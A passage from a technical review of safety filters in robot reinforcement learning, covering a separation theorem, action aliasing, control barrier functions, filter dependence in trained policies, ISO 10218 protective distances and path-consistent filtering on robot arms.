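The third claim depends on one equation. Let V(s) be the best total reward obtainable from state s, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] be the reward for taking command a and then continuing as well as possible from the next state, s′. Then

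max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe command and no unsafe ones. The left side determines the best reward in the filtered problem, and the right side determines the best reward for a policy that must choose safe commands itself. Since γ is less than 1, each problem has only one solution for V, so the two solutions must be the same.

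The benchmark here is the best *safe* policy. For the delivery robot, that policy earns 10 points, whereas the constrained problem with a 1% crash budget allows 11. The robot still loses that extra point with the filter, and the theorem shows only that it loses no more than the safety requirement itself makes unavoidable.

The theorem also assumes the largest possible safe set. With a smaller one, the same argument shows that the policy can become as good as any policy that stays inside the smaller set. For example, the cautious filter would hold the robot driving at a wall to 1.63 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, however long the policy trained. Oh and colleagues summarise their result as applying to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the proof covers only a perfect one. The proof also assumes that the filter stays fixed, so it does not apply to the quadrotor's filter during the period when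 its safe set was still being updated.

### Tests on a car that is safe once it stops

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Their robot was a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back. The policy set the torque on each driven wheel. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square.

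This car has 72 sensor readings in one task and 40 in the other, too many to compute the maximal safe set on a grid. The team instead used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that avoids collisions and a network that estimates how safe each situation is. They built two filters from these. The *value-based filter* blocks a command if the estimated safety is below a threshold. The *rollout-based filter* simulates the command followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and allows the command only if the simulated car safely reaches a near standstill.

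Both filtered policies learned by soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. The team compared them with CPO and with SAC without a filter, where a collision simply ended the run. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle:

| Method | Violations during training | Reward in Goal | Reward in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | About the same as SAC with value filter | Highest |
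| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | About the same as SAC with rollout filter | Similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC without filter | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | No higher than with a filter | Clearly below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower; caught up with longer training | Almost none; with longer training, similar to unfiltered SAC |

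These results are good evidence that a filter need not limit a policy's performance, at least on two fairly simple tasks. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter blocked some safe commands and allowed some unsafe ones, which led to collisions. The team chose its threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the best combination of reward and safety. The rollout-based filter allowed no unsafe commands, but it could block a safe one whenever the learned backup policy failed to find a way to stop.

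The theorem does not explain the filtered car's higher reward in Circle either. The unfiltered car could have learned the same safe driving and earned the same reward, so its best possible reward is at least as high, and it must have learned a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by cutting out unproductive exploration near the walls.

The comparison also favours the filters for reasons that have little to do with whether the constraint is in the training objective or applied to the actions. The backup policy trained for 2 million steps beforehand, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and the table does not count any collisions from that stage. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks, so they would not have to repeat all of this training each time. CPO used a smaller network, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. It also learns only from fresh runs,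 whereas SAC reuses old data, so CPO would probably have needed more steps even without a constraint. A version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier would have isolated the effect of the filter better.

The rollout-based filter's guarantee depends on two facts about this simulation. First, a stationary car is safe because the pillars and walls do not move, so the filter only needs to look ahead until the car has stopped. An aircraft has no such resting state, and a car that stops on a motorway may be in more danger. Second, the filter predicts with the same simulator in which the car drives, so its predictions are exact. On a real car, the filter would need a safety margin to allow for errors in its model.

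The rollout-based filter, which has the guarantee, can also need at least 100 times as much computation as the value-based filter. The value-based filter adds roughly one network evaluation per command, which takes about 85,000 multiplications for a network of the size used here. The rollout-based filter may have to evaluate the backup policy 100 times, which takes about 8.5 million multiplications, and also simulate 100 steps of the car's motion.

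### When different commands have the same effect

Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hard constraints slowed learning or limited the final policy, and reports of *chattering*, the jerky motion of a robot whose filter keeps overriding its policy's commands. Some of these problems arise when engineers add a filter to a policy that trained without one, a case the theorem does not cover. If the policy trains with the filter and jerky motion lowers its reward, an optimal policy won't chatter. But it may still propose unsafe commands all the time and rely on the filter to correct them. This becomes a problem if engineers later remove the filter, as in the humanoid experiment in the next section.

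Filters can also deprive the learner of information, as the quadrotor's filter did when control switched rapidly between it and the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain how projecting filters can do this through an effect they call *action aliasing*.

Suppose the robot driving at a wall has a limit of 1.63 m/s at its current distance, but would do best at 1.2 m/s because it has to turn soon. Whether the policy proposes 2 m/s or 3 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 1.63 m/s. The robot moves identically and earns the same reward in both cases, so the data don't show that 2 m/s is closer to the best speed. Because the reward is flat above the limit, a policy that learns by following the reward's slope gets no signal there to propose a lower speed.

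How badly this affects training depends on where engineers place the filter:

- With the filter in the *environment*, the learning algorithm sees only the proposed command and the result. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the future reward q(s, u) for each proposed command u. An accurate critic is flat above 1.63 m/s. An inaccurate one may still slope, and the slope can happen to lead the policy back.
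- With the filter in the *policy*, the algorithm treats the projection Φ as the policy's last layer and differentiates through it. By the chain rule, the slope is dq/du = (dq/dΦ)(dΦ/du). Above the limit, dΦ/du is exactly zero, however inaccurate the critic is.

With several command variables, the signal disappears only in the direction that the filter blocks, so the robot could still learn to steer while the filter was limiting its speed.

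Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable reward, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' theorem. The two papers' other findings are also compatible, because the theorem concerns the policy that an algorithm reaches if it finds the optimum, while action aliasing can stop the algorithm from finding it. Convergence proofs mostly cover simple cases, such as learning with a table of states, and rarely apply to large neural networks.

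Randomness can help, because a policy that varies its commands around 1.8 m/s will sometimes propose less than 1.63 m/s and learn that slower driving brings more reward. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for one group of algorithms that choose commands at random and estimate the value of states instead of individual commands. SAC also varies its commands, which may be one reason the filters did not hold back Oh and colleagues' car.

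Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same command in the same state. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a simplified quadrotor, steering around an obstacle and managing a building's energy use. Putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were about equal. With the filter in the policy, several training runs never converged.

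A common remedy is to subtract a penalty, w‖u − Φ(u)‖², from the reward whenever the policy proposes an unsafe command u. This encourages the policy to propose 2 m/s rather than 3 m/s, but it also puts a safety term back into the training objective, which the separation theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. In principle, the penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable reward, because the best safe policy can avoid it by proposing only safe commands. In practice, a policy that explores at random near the limit will sometimes exceed it and be penalized, so it may learn to stay further away. That could be why penalties slightly reduced the reward of a randomly exploring policy in the steering task, where the best path runs close to the obstacle. They helped the same algorithm on the other three tasks. For TD3 on the pendulum, a large w made the results much worse.

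With suitable corrections, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on all four tasks when the learning algorithm was TD3. Training took 3 to 12 times as long, mainly because the algorithm had to differentiate through the projection. After training, the robot solves the same projection problem with either method.

### Comparisons on other tasks

Sauer compared the two families without proposing a method of his own. He tested CPO and a Lagrangian method against learned *shields*, which are filters trained alongside the policy, in seven simulated environments. Neither family was better overall, because the results depended on the task, and training settings could also make a large difference.

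Sauer also classified about 30 published algorithms. Every one he lists as avoiding all violations during training needs some prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. The car's rollout-based filter fits this pattern, since it had an exact simulator. Filters that learn entirely from experience make mistakes while learning, so they lose their main advantage over a cost budget.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared its learned filter with a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian method and a relative of CPO. On a simple moving mass and a Safety Gym task, the filter earned the highest reward among the methods that had no violations when starting from states where safety was possible. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without touching a protected region, it achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward of an unfiltered policy. Developers usually tune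 their own method more carefully than its rivals, so Sauer's mixed findings are the better guide to what an engineer should expect.

The FAITH filter is a network that adds a correction to each command, so the robot needs no simulation or optimisation while it moves. Zhang and colleagues apply a version of the separation theorem to the filter, but they say the result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

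Their humanoid also encountered a case that the theorem does not cover. A hard enough push can put the robot outside Ω*, where a perfect filter cannot help. In that case, the FAITH filter shifts the command towards the one with the lowest predicted harm. When the researchers pushed the humanoid hard next to a region representing a person, it gave up its balance and fell away from that region.

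## A humanoid trained with a filter and run without it

Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes that the filter used in training stays on the robot afterwards. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with a safety filter and a reward term that discouraged reliance on it, then removed the filter, so the remaining constraint was internal. The policies ran this way first on a simulated point robot and then on a Unitree G1, a humanoid.

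### Control barrier functions

The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a round robot near a round obstacle, h can be the gap between their edges. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where the designer chooses the positive number α. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Even a robot that always uses the full allowance only shrinks the gap as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

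The quadrotor's filter acted only at the edge of the safe set, where it applied the strongest correction. A barrier filter starts to slow the robot earlier and more gently. The designer can also write h down directly instead of calculating it on a grid, but then has to show that some available command meets the condition in every safe state. This is easy if commands set the robot's velocity directly, because stopping always works, but harder if the robot has limited brakes, because an h that measures only the gap between two edges ignores speed. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, separately covers limited actuators and constraints that the command affects only through acceleration.

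For a robot that sets its velocity v, the rate of change of h is a·v, where a = ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest. Writing b = −αh, the condition becomes a·v ≥ b. Only the part of v along a matters, so the smallest sufficient change adds just enough of a:

v_safe = v if a·v ≥ b; otherwise v + (b − a·v) a/‖a‖².

Suppose an obstacle of radius 0.3 m stands at the origin and a robot of radius 0.2 m is at (−1, 0), so that h = 0.5 m and a = (−1, 0). With α = 1 per second, b is −0.5. The policy outputs v = (0.8, 0.3) m/s, which gives a·v = −0.8 and violates the condition by 0.3. The filter therefore adds 0.3a and sends (0.5, 0.3). The robot approaches more slowly but keeps its sideways speed, so it can still pass the obstacle. With a gap of 0.1 m, the filter would allow an approach speed of only 0.1 m/s.

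With α = 2, the speed limit at 0.5 m would be 1 m/s, so the filter would have passed the original command. A larger α is less conservative but requires a robot that can brake harder. A robot approaching head-on at the limit has to decelerate at αv, which at 0.5 m is 0.5 m/s² when α = 1 and 2 m/s² when α = 2.

### A penalty for needing the filter

During training, CBF-RL corrects every unsafe command in this way. It also adds a term to the reward:

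r_cbf = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the command that the policy proposed. The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the condition, and the rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction grows. With σ = 0.5, the value used for the point robot, each contributes about −0.3 in the example above. Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100, so the proposal would cost about 60 points, whereas a step at full speed towards the goal earned at most 20. Like the penalty on unsafe proposals in the previous section, this term counteracts action aliasing.

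The point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, all in random positions. Yang and colleagues trained four policies and measured their success rates over 1,000 random simulated environments:

| Training | Success with runtime filter | Success without runtime filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
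| Ordinary training | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter had come to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy from ordinary training, which had at least been exposed to collisions. While the filter stayed on, the penalty made almost no difference, as we would expect from the separation theorem.

The policies learned most of the constraint from the penalty. In tests without a runtime filter, adding the filter to training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which chance could explain in a test of this size. The filter may have helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed. The policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone. But the paper gives no spread across repeated training runs,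 so part of that difference could be chance variation between runs. The filter had clearer benefits during training, when it prevented safety violations and made learning faster.

When run without the filter, even the policy trained with both failed in 7.3% of environments, compared with 1.0% when run with it. Ordinary training may also be a weak baseline, since its explicit penalty for a collision was only 1 point.

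### Dependence in other experiments

Policies trained with a filter do not always come to depend on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compared 880 policies trained with and without *run time assurance*, an aerospace term for safety filtering. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced speed limits that tightened near the target. The team trained each configuration with ten random seeds and tested every final policy 100 times, with the filter on and off.

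These are the success rates for policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience. The filter was rollout-based, like one of the two in the car experiments:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
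| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks making the policy dependent on it, and that penalizing interventions reduces this risk. Whether a particular policy became dependent varied with the random seed.

A policy can also depend on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it, because a spacecraft can break the speed limits and still dock. With another filter, which used a predefined safe set, PPO policies trained without a penalty docked in 85% of 2D tests with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, compared with about 1.2 of 703 steps for policies trained with the penalty.

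The team also tried recording the filter's command in the training data as if the policy had chosen it. PPO policies trained this way never docked in the same 2D task, even with the filter on. In the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps when run without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties and no filter worked best for policies that will run without a filter. If violations during training are unacceptable, they recommend using both penalties and a filter. CBF-RL's results fit this advice, since its penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty and filter together.

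Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report a more extreme case in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. A policy they trained with SAC behind a filter collided in 98% of episodes once they removed the filter. They attribute this both to action aliasing and to a gap in the data, because the filter keeps the robot away from near-collisions and the policy never learns what to do in one.

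They also tested CBF-RL without a filter on their own tasks. A single robot controlled by velocity commands collided in 0.3% of episodes. With three robots, four obstacles and acceleration commands, the rate rose to 67.3%. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL for single robots, and the team that ran this comparison has a competing method. Still, the results show that a policy that succeeds without a filter on a simple task may fail without one on a harder task.

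The competing method generates near-collision states, calculates the filter's action in each, and trains the policy to copy those actions. In the hardest case, it reduced the collision rate from 67.3% to 8.3%. When robots trained this way sensed only their immediate surroundings, they had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all the tasks.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can stray without a filter. If a velocity-controlled robot starts in the safe set and its commands never violate the barrier condition by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. When h = −ν/α, the condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least ν, so a command that falls short by ν still keeps h from falling. With α = 1 per second and ν = 0.05 m/s, the robot can intrude by at most 5 cm, so a slightly wider margin would prevent contact.

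ν is hard to establish because training measures the policy's average error over sampled states, while the bound depends on the largest error in any state the robot reaches. The team can turn the average into a limit on the probability of a collision at each step, but only if the training samples cover the states the robot will encounter. Without that assumption, engineers would have to verify the network itself, as in the collision-avoidance case.

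### Obstacles and stairs

For the G1, Yang and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them to the robot without further training. Each policy sent position targets to 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, h was again the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, treated as a cylinder. A depth camera located the obstacles, and the robot steered away from them even when its velocity command would have led to a collision.

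On stairs, the danger was hitting a toe against the next riser, the vertical face of a step, so the researchers defined h as the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to that riser. The robot could not see the stairs and had to infer their shape from its own joints and movements. It climbed wooden steps with 14 cm risers, outdoor concrete steps of similar height, and indoor stairs with 30 cm risers. On the indoor stairs, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without the CBF changes. The barrier may not explain all of that difference, because the stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised forces on the swinging foot.

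These tests are demonstrations. The paper does not report the number of attempts or failures on the real robot, so the tests cannot be used to estimate how often it would hit an obstacle or fall.

### Why remove the filter?

Yang and colleagues object to runtime filters because they require extra computation, need accurate estimates of the robot's state, and restrict exploration. The computation objection is weak when there is one obstacle, because the correction takes about 20 arithmetic operations, while the G1's policy network needs more than 165,000 multiplications for each command, not counting its first layer. Finding the obstacle in the camera data takes much more computation than either formula, but this policy needs the obstacle's position anyway.

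Filtering takes longer when several constraints apply at once, because the simple formula handles only one. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 ms for a filter that jointly corrected the commands of 20 robots, a third of the time available between commands. Their policy took 0.6 ms per robot. The joint filter also needs every robot's position and proposed command, which requires communication.

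The same two lead researchers had already run a filter on a G1 in *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). The filter sat above the walking policy and adjusted the velocity commands sent to it. From recordings of the robot walking, they trained a model of how far its actual motion departed from the command. The filter used this model to limit the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Using only its onboard sensors, the robot walked outdoors among people, so a filter for obstacle avoidance is evidently practical on this machine. But the guarantee applies only to the walking policy in the recordings, so engineers who installed a different policy would need new recordings before they could rely on the probability limit.

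Restricted exploration doesn't justify removing the filter after training either, because exploration takes place during training, when CBF-RL also uses a filter. A policy trained without a filter may perform poorly when engineers add one later. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) addresses this problem by training the policy with the filter and then keeping it, and includes tests on a real Crazyflie drone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

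State estimation matters most on the stairs. When avoiding an obstacle, the G1 can estimate h from its camera, and engineers can allow for error by subtracting a margin. If the measured gap might be 10 cm too large, the filter can use h − 0.1. On the stairs, the simulator supplied each riser's position, but the real robot had no sensor that could measure the distance to it, so a runtime filter would have had no value of h to use. The policy could still climb because it had learned during training to associate joint measurements with steps the robot could not see. A sensor that measured the stairs would make a filter possible there too.

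## Robot arms near people

A factory arm can injure someone whichever program runs it, so industrial safety rules limit the motion of the arm itself. The main ones are ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for arms that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program, since an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

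The standard describes two main ways for an arm to keep moving near people without a fence. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the arm slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. In *power and force limiting*, the arm may touch a person, but force and pressure must stay below limits that the 2025 edition lists for 29 body regions. The limits also depend on whether the body part can recoil (*transient* contact) or the arm clamps it in place (*quasi-static* contact). Integrators, the firms that install robot cells, must now measure the contact forces. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring to remain the better choice for fast work.

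Both methods are external constraints. In a typical monitored cell, a laser scanner covers the floor around the arm and triggers the brakes through separate safety electronics, so engineers could replace the task program with a learned policy and the arm would still stop. This guarantees that the arm is at rest by the time a person reaches it, though the person can still walk into it. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial settings and excludes household and medical robots, as well as service robots that deal with the public.

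### The protective distance

The formula for the distance at which the arm must start to stop is now in a binding annex of the standard. For an arm at constant speed before it brakes, it reads

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the braking time. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a fast walk. Take an arm that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes at 5 m/s²:

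| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks before the arm is at rest | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | How far the arm moves before it starts braking | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| S_s | The arm's braking distance | 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.225 m |
| C | How far a person can reach into the field before the sensor detects them | 0.15 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | 0.05 m |
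| S_p | Protective distance | 1.215 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the required separation distance, so any delay increases the floor area that must stay clear, even if the arm hardly moves. Another 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.31 m to the distance. If the arm can reach 0.8 m in every direction, the circle of floor that must stay clear grows from 12.8 to 17.0 m². To keep the original distance despite this delay, engineers would have to slow the arm to 1.10 m/s. With the original reaction time, a heavy workpiece that halves the braking deceleration raises the distance to 1.92 m.

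Published examples can give much shorter separation distances than this. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common industrial arm, moving at 5 m/s, before adding C and the error in the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 ms, which is two cycles of the arm's own control loop, and a stop within 0.1 s and 5 cm. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m. In a real safety system, the scanner, safety controller and brakes also add delay.

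*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the three zones used in many robot cells. The arm runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down in the yellow zone and stops in the red zone. Measuring distances more finely can recover some of the working time lost to slowing and stopping. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) measured the distances between individual points on the person and on the arm, which restricted the arm less than a zone drawn around its base. In that set-up, the arm slowed when the person was 1.58 m away and stopped when their head came within 0.85 m.

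### Lost production in two factories

A larger protective field lets the arm move faster, but it extends further into where people walk past. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, measured this trade-off in two working cells at two companies. A camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software then replayed their movements against several possible fields, counted the stops each field would have caused, and compared the time lost to stops with the time lost to slower motion.

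In one cell, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells, so output had been about 8% lower under the old settings than under the new ones. That difference is the loss from a poorly chosen field. Measuring the total loss from the safety rules would require a comparison with an arm that never slowed for anyone, which nobody could responsibly test with workers present. The companies' confidentiality agreements also kept most of the data unpublished.

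Bajrami and colleagues cite a larger gain under more favourable conditions. A method that continuously recalculates the zones cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones under ISO/TS 15066, but its developers assumed that the system already knew the person's position. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

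The camera produces a proposal and never controls the arm. A safety engineer reviews the proposal and puts it through the usual acceptance tests, so a tracking error can lead to a poor proposal but cannot switch off the scanner. The two companies required this separation before allowing the installation. They were also reluctant to change a cell that had already passed its tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment, so some conservatism remains even after engineers know how to remove it.

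### A filter that pushes a policy off course

The installed program in such a cell usually follows a fixed path, and after a stop it can continue from where it left off. A learned policy chooses its next motion from what its cameras and joint sensors measure, so a safety intervention can change what it does next. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this problem in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) using *diffusion policies*, which are neural networks that learn from recorded demonstrations and generate motions by gradually turning random numbers into a sequence of actions, called a *chunk*.

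A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations, which cover only a limited range of situations. People usually record these demonstrations without a safety filter, so the data do not show how to continue after a filter has pushed the arm aside. When that happens, the policy receives inputs unlike those in its training data, a problem called *distribution shift*. Its next action may then be poor and take the arm even further from the situations in the data.

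A barrier-function filter can cause such a shift because it limits how fast the gap between the arm and a person can close. Suppose a hand is 10 cm from the arm and the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 0.1 m/s. If the hand approaches from the side at 0.5 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.4 m/s, and within half a second it is about 20 cm off its path. The filter has kept the arm clear of the hand, but the policy now has to pick up a block from a position that no demonstrator used.

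*Path-consistent safety filtering* (PACS) changes only the arm's speed along the path that the policy chose. It works in four steps:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of changes in joint position. The software adds them up to obtain a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest smooth motion through the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of this motion, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and checks whether the combination is safe.
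4. If it is, the arm carries out the short piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts in a safe state and never begins a motion without a verified way to stop. The safety argument is therefore an induction over time steps, and it does not depend on how the policy produced the waypoints.

The check calculates every place the person could be while the arm moves and brakes. In a simplified version, if a sensor locates a hand with an error of at most ε and a delay of δ, and the hand moves no faster than v_h, then t seconds from now it must lie within a distance

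ε + v_h(δ + t)

of the measured position. With an error of 2 cm, a delay of 0.05 s and a speed of 1.6 m/s, the radius reaches 42 cm after 0.2 s. The filter does a similar calculation for the arm, allowing for error in how closely it follows its path, and looks for an overlap between the two regions. This is the reasoning behind the protective distance, applied to the arm's actual motion instead of a fixed field on the floor.

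For separation monitoring, the arm must be at rest wherever the regions overlap, but for contact tasks it may keep moving if its kinetic energy is below a limit. Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move, 0.014 joules for one that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face, based on the risk to the eye. For an effective moving mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

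### Task success with and without the filter

The team first tested the filter in simulation, with a ball moving around the table as the obstacle. The policy had to lift a block (Lift), move a can (Can) and fit a square nut onto a peg (Square). These are the success rates over 100 attempts at each task, with all the filters set to prevent contact:

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
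| Original gripper controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Joint-motion planner, no filter | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path braking, one action at a time | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS, whole chunk | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |

Braking along the path barely reduced the policy's performance compared with the same planner without a filter. But the planner itself reduced the average from 91% to 70%, probably because converting gripper motions into joint motions introduced small errors. An engineer who had to add this conversion to use the filter would count that loss as part of the filter's effect on performance. The gap between the last two rows shows why the filter needs the whole chunk. Older path-consistent filters accept one goal at a time, so they either stop at every waypoint or skip some.

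The team then ran 30 trials of each task on a Franka FR3, a seven-joint arm. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table:

| Task | Policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% |
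| Feeding with a fork | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

SmolVLA is a policy that also takes instructions in words. The feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, followed by a demonstration with a real person. Every unfiltered run broke the safety condition, and none of the filtered runs did. The condition fails even without a collision if a person could have moved into the arm's way. With a barrier-function filter, success in the sorting task fell to 43%.

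That difference of 37 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in 30 trials. It is harder to establish that PACS has no effect on success, because 24 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The comparison also covers only one barrier-function design, which the developers of PACS chose. A policy trained with such a filter from the start would have had data from the states the filter leads to.

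The filter took 0.20 ms per safety check, leaving most of each millisecond free, while the barrier-function filter took 0.64 ms. Planning a new path took about 5 ms, but the real tasks required a new path only once every 0.2 s. With nobody in the workspace, the planner shortened a version of the sorting task from 25.2 to 21.7 s because it found faster motions through the same waypoints.

PACS passes the replacement test because its safety proof covers any policy that supplies waypoints. The proof assumes that the sensors locate people within the stated error and that nobody moves faster than a set limit. Whether a policy still completes its task depends on the policy's design. Römer and colleagues gave their policies camera images and joint angles but no explicit speeds, so a slow or stationary arm produced inputs much like those in the demonstrations.

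The arm loses the ability to go around obstacles. If someone rests a hand in its path, it waits, even when there is plenty of room to pass. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around stationary obstacles to future work.

### ATACOM: building the constraint into the action space

PACS works with a trained policy. For an arm that learns by trial and error, *ATACOM* ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes the meaning of the policy's outputs so that, in an ideal model, every possible output is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory and tests it on a real arm.

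The designer writes each constraint as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0 that measures the remaining room, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. A motion along the surface changes k and μ by opposite amounts, so k stays at or below zero as long as μ is not negative. ATACOM computes the directions that run along the surface and lets the policy choose only how far to move in each. The full command is

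(u_s, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu,

where u is the policy's output, u_s the command sent to the robot and u_μ a virtual command for the slack. The columns of B are the permitted directions. The matrix J describes how the commands change the constraints, and J⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels ψ, the change in the constraints that would happen without any command, and the second pulls the robot back if c = k + μ has drifted away from zero.

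An arm moving straight at a wall shows the effect. If the policy's output is a speed u and the wall is a distance μ away, the arm moves at

u_s = u · α/√(1 + α²), with α = e^(βμ) − 1,

where the designer chooses β. With β = 4 per metre, the arm moves at 99% of the requested speed when it is 50 cm from the wall, 44% at 10 cm and 8% at 2 cm. At the wall itself, the factor is zero. A request for 2 m/s still produces a different speed from a request for 3 m/s until the arm reaches the wall, so this mapping avoids most of the action aliasing that projection causes. In exchange, it slows some motions that would have been safe.

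ATACOM is an external constraint by the replacement test, since its formula limits the motion whatever policy supplies u. But the policy learns with the constraint in place, as part of how the arm responds, much like friction. If engineers then remove ATACOM, the same outputs produce different motions and the policy may no longer work.

### Learning air hockey on a real arm

Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to let a KUKA iiwa, a seven-joint arm, continue learning on a real air hockey table. The arm had to hit a puck into a goal while respecting 21 constraints, 14 on its joint positions and 7 to keep its parts from hitting the table or the table's edges. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones, because small differences in how the real arm and puck moved made its shots miss.

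After 3,000 practice attempts on the real table, which took about 24 hours, the success rate reached 71%. A conventional planner succeeded 30% of the time, although it hit the puck harder, at 1.23 m/s compared with 0.97 m/s. The policy scored below its starting level after 500 attempts before it improved. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero throughout, so the arm could perform badly while learning without damaging the table.

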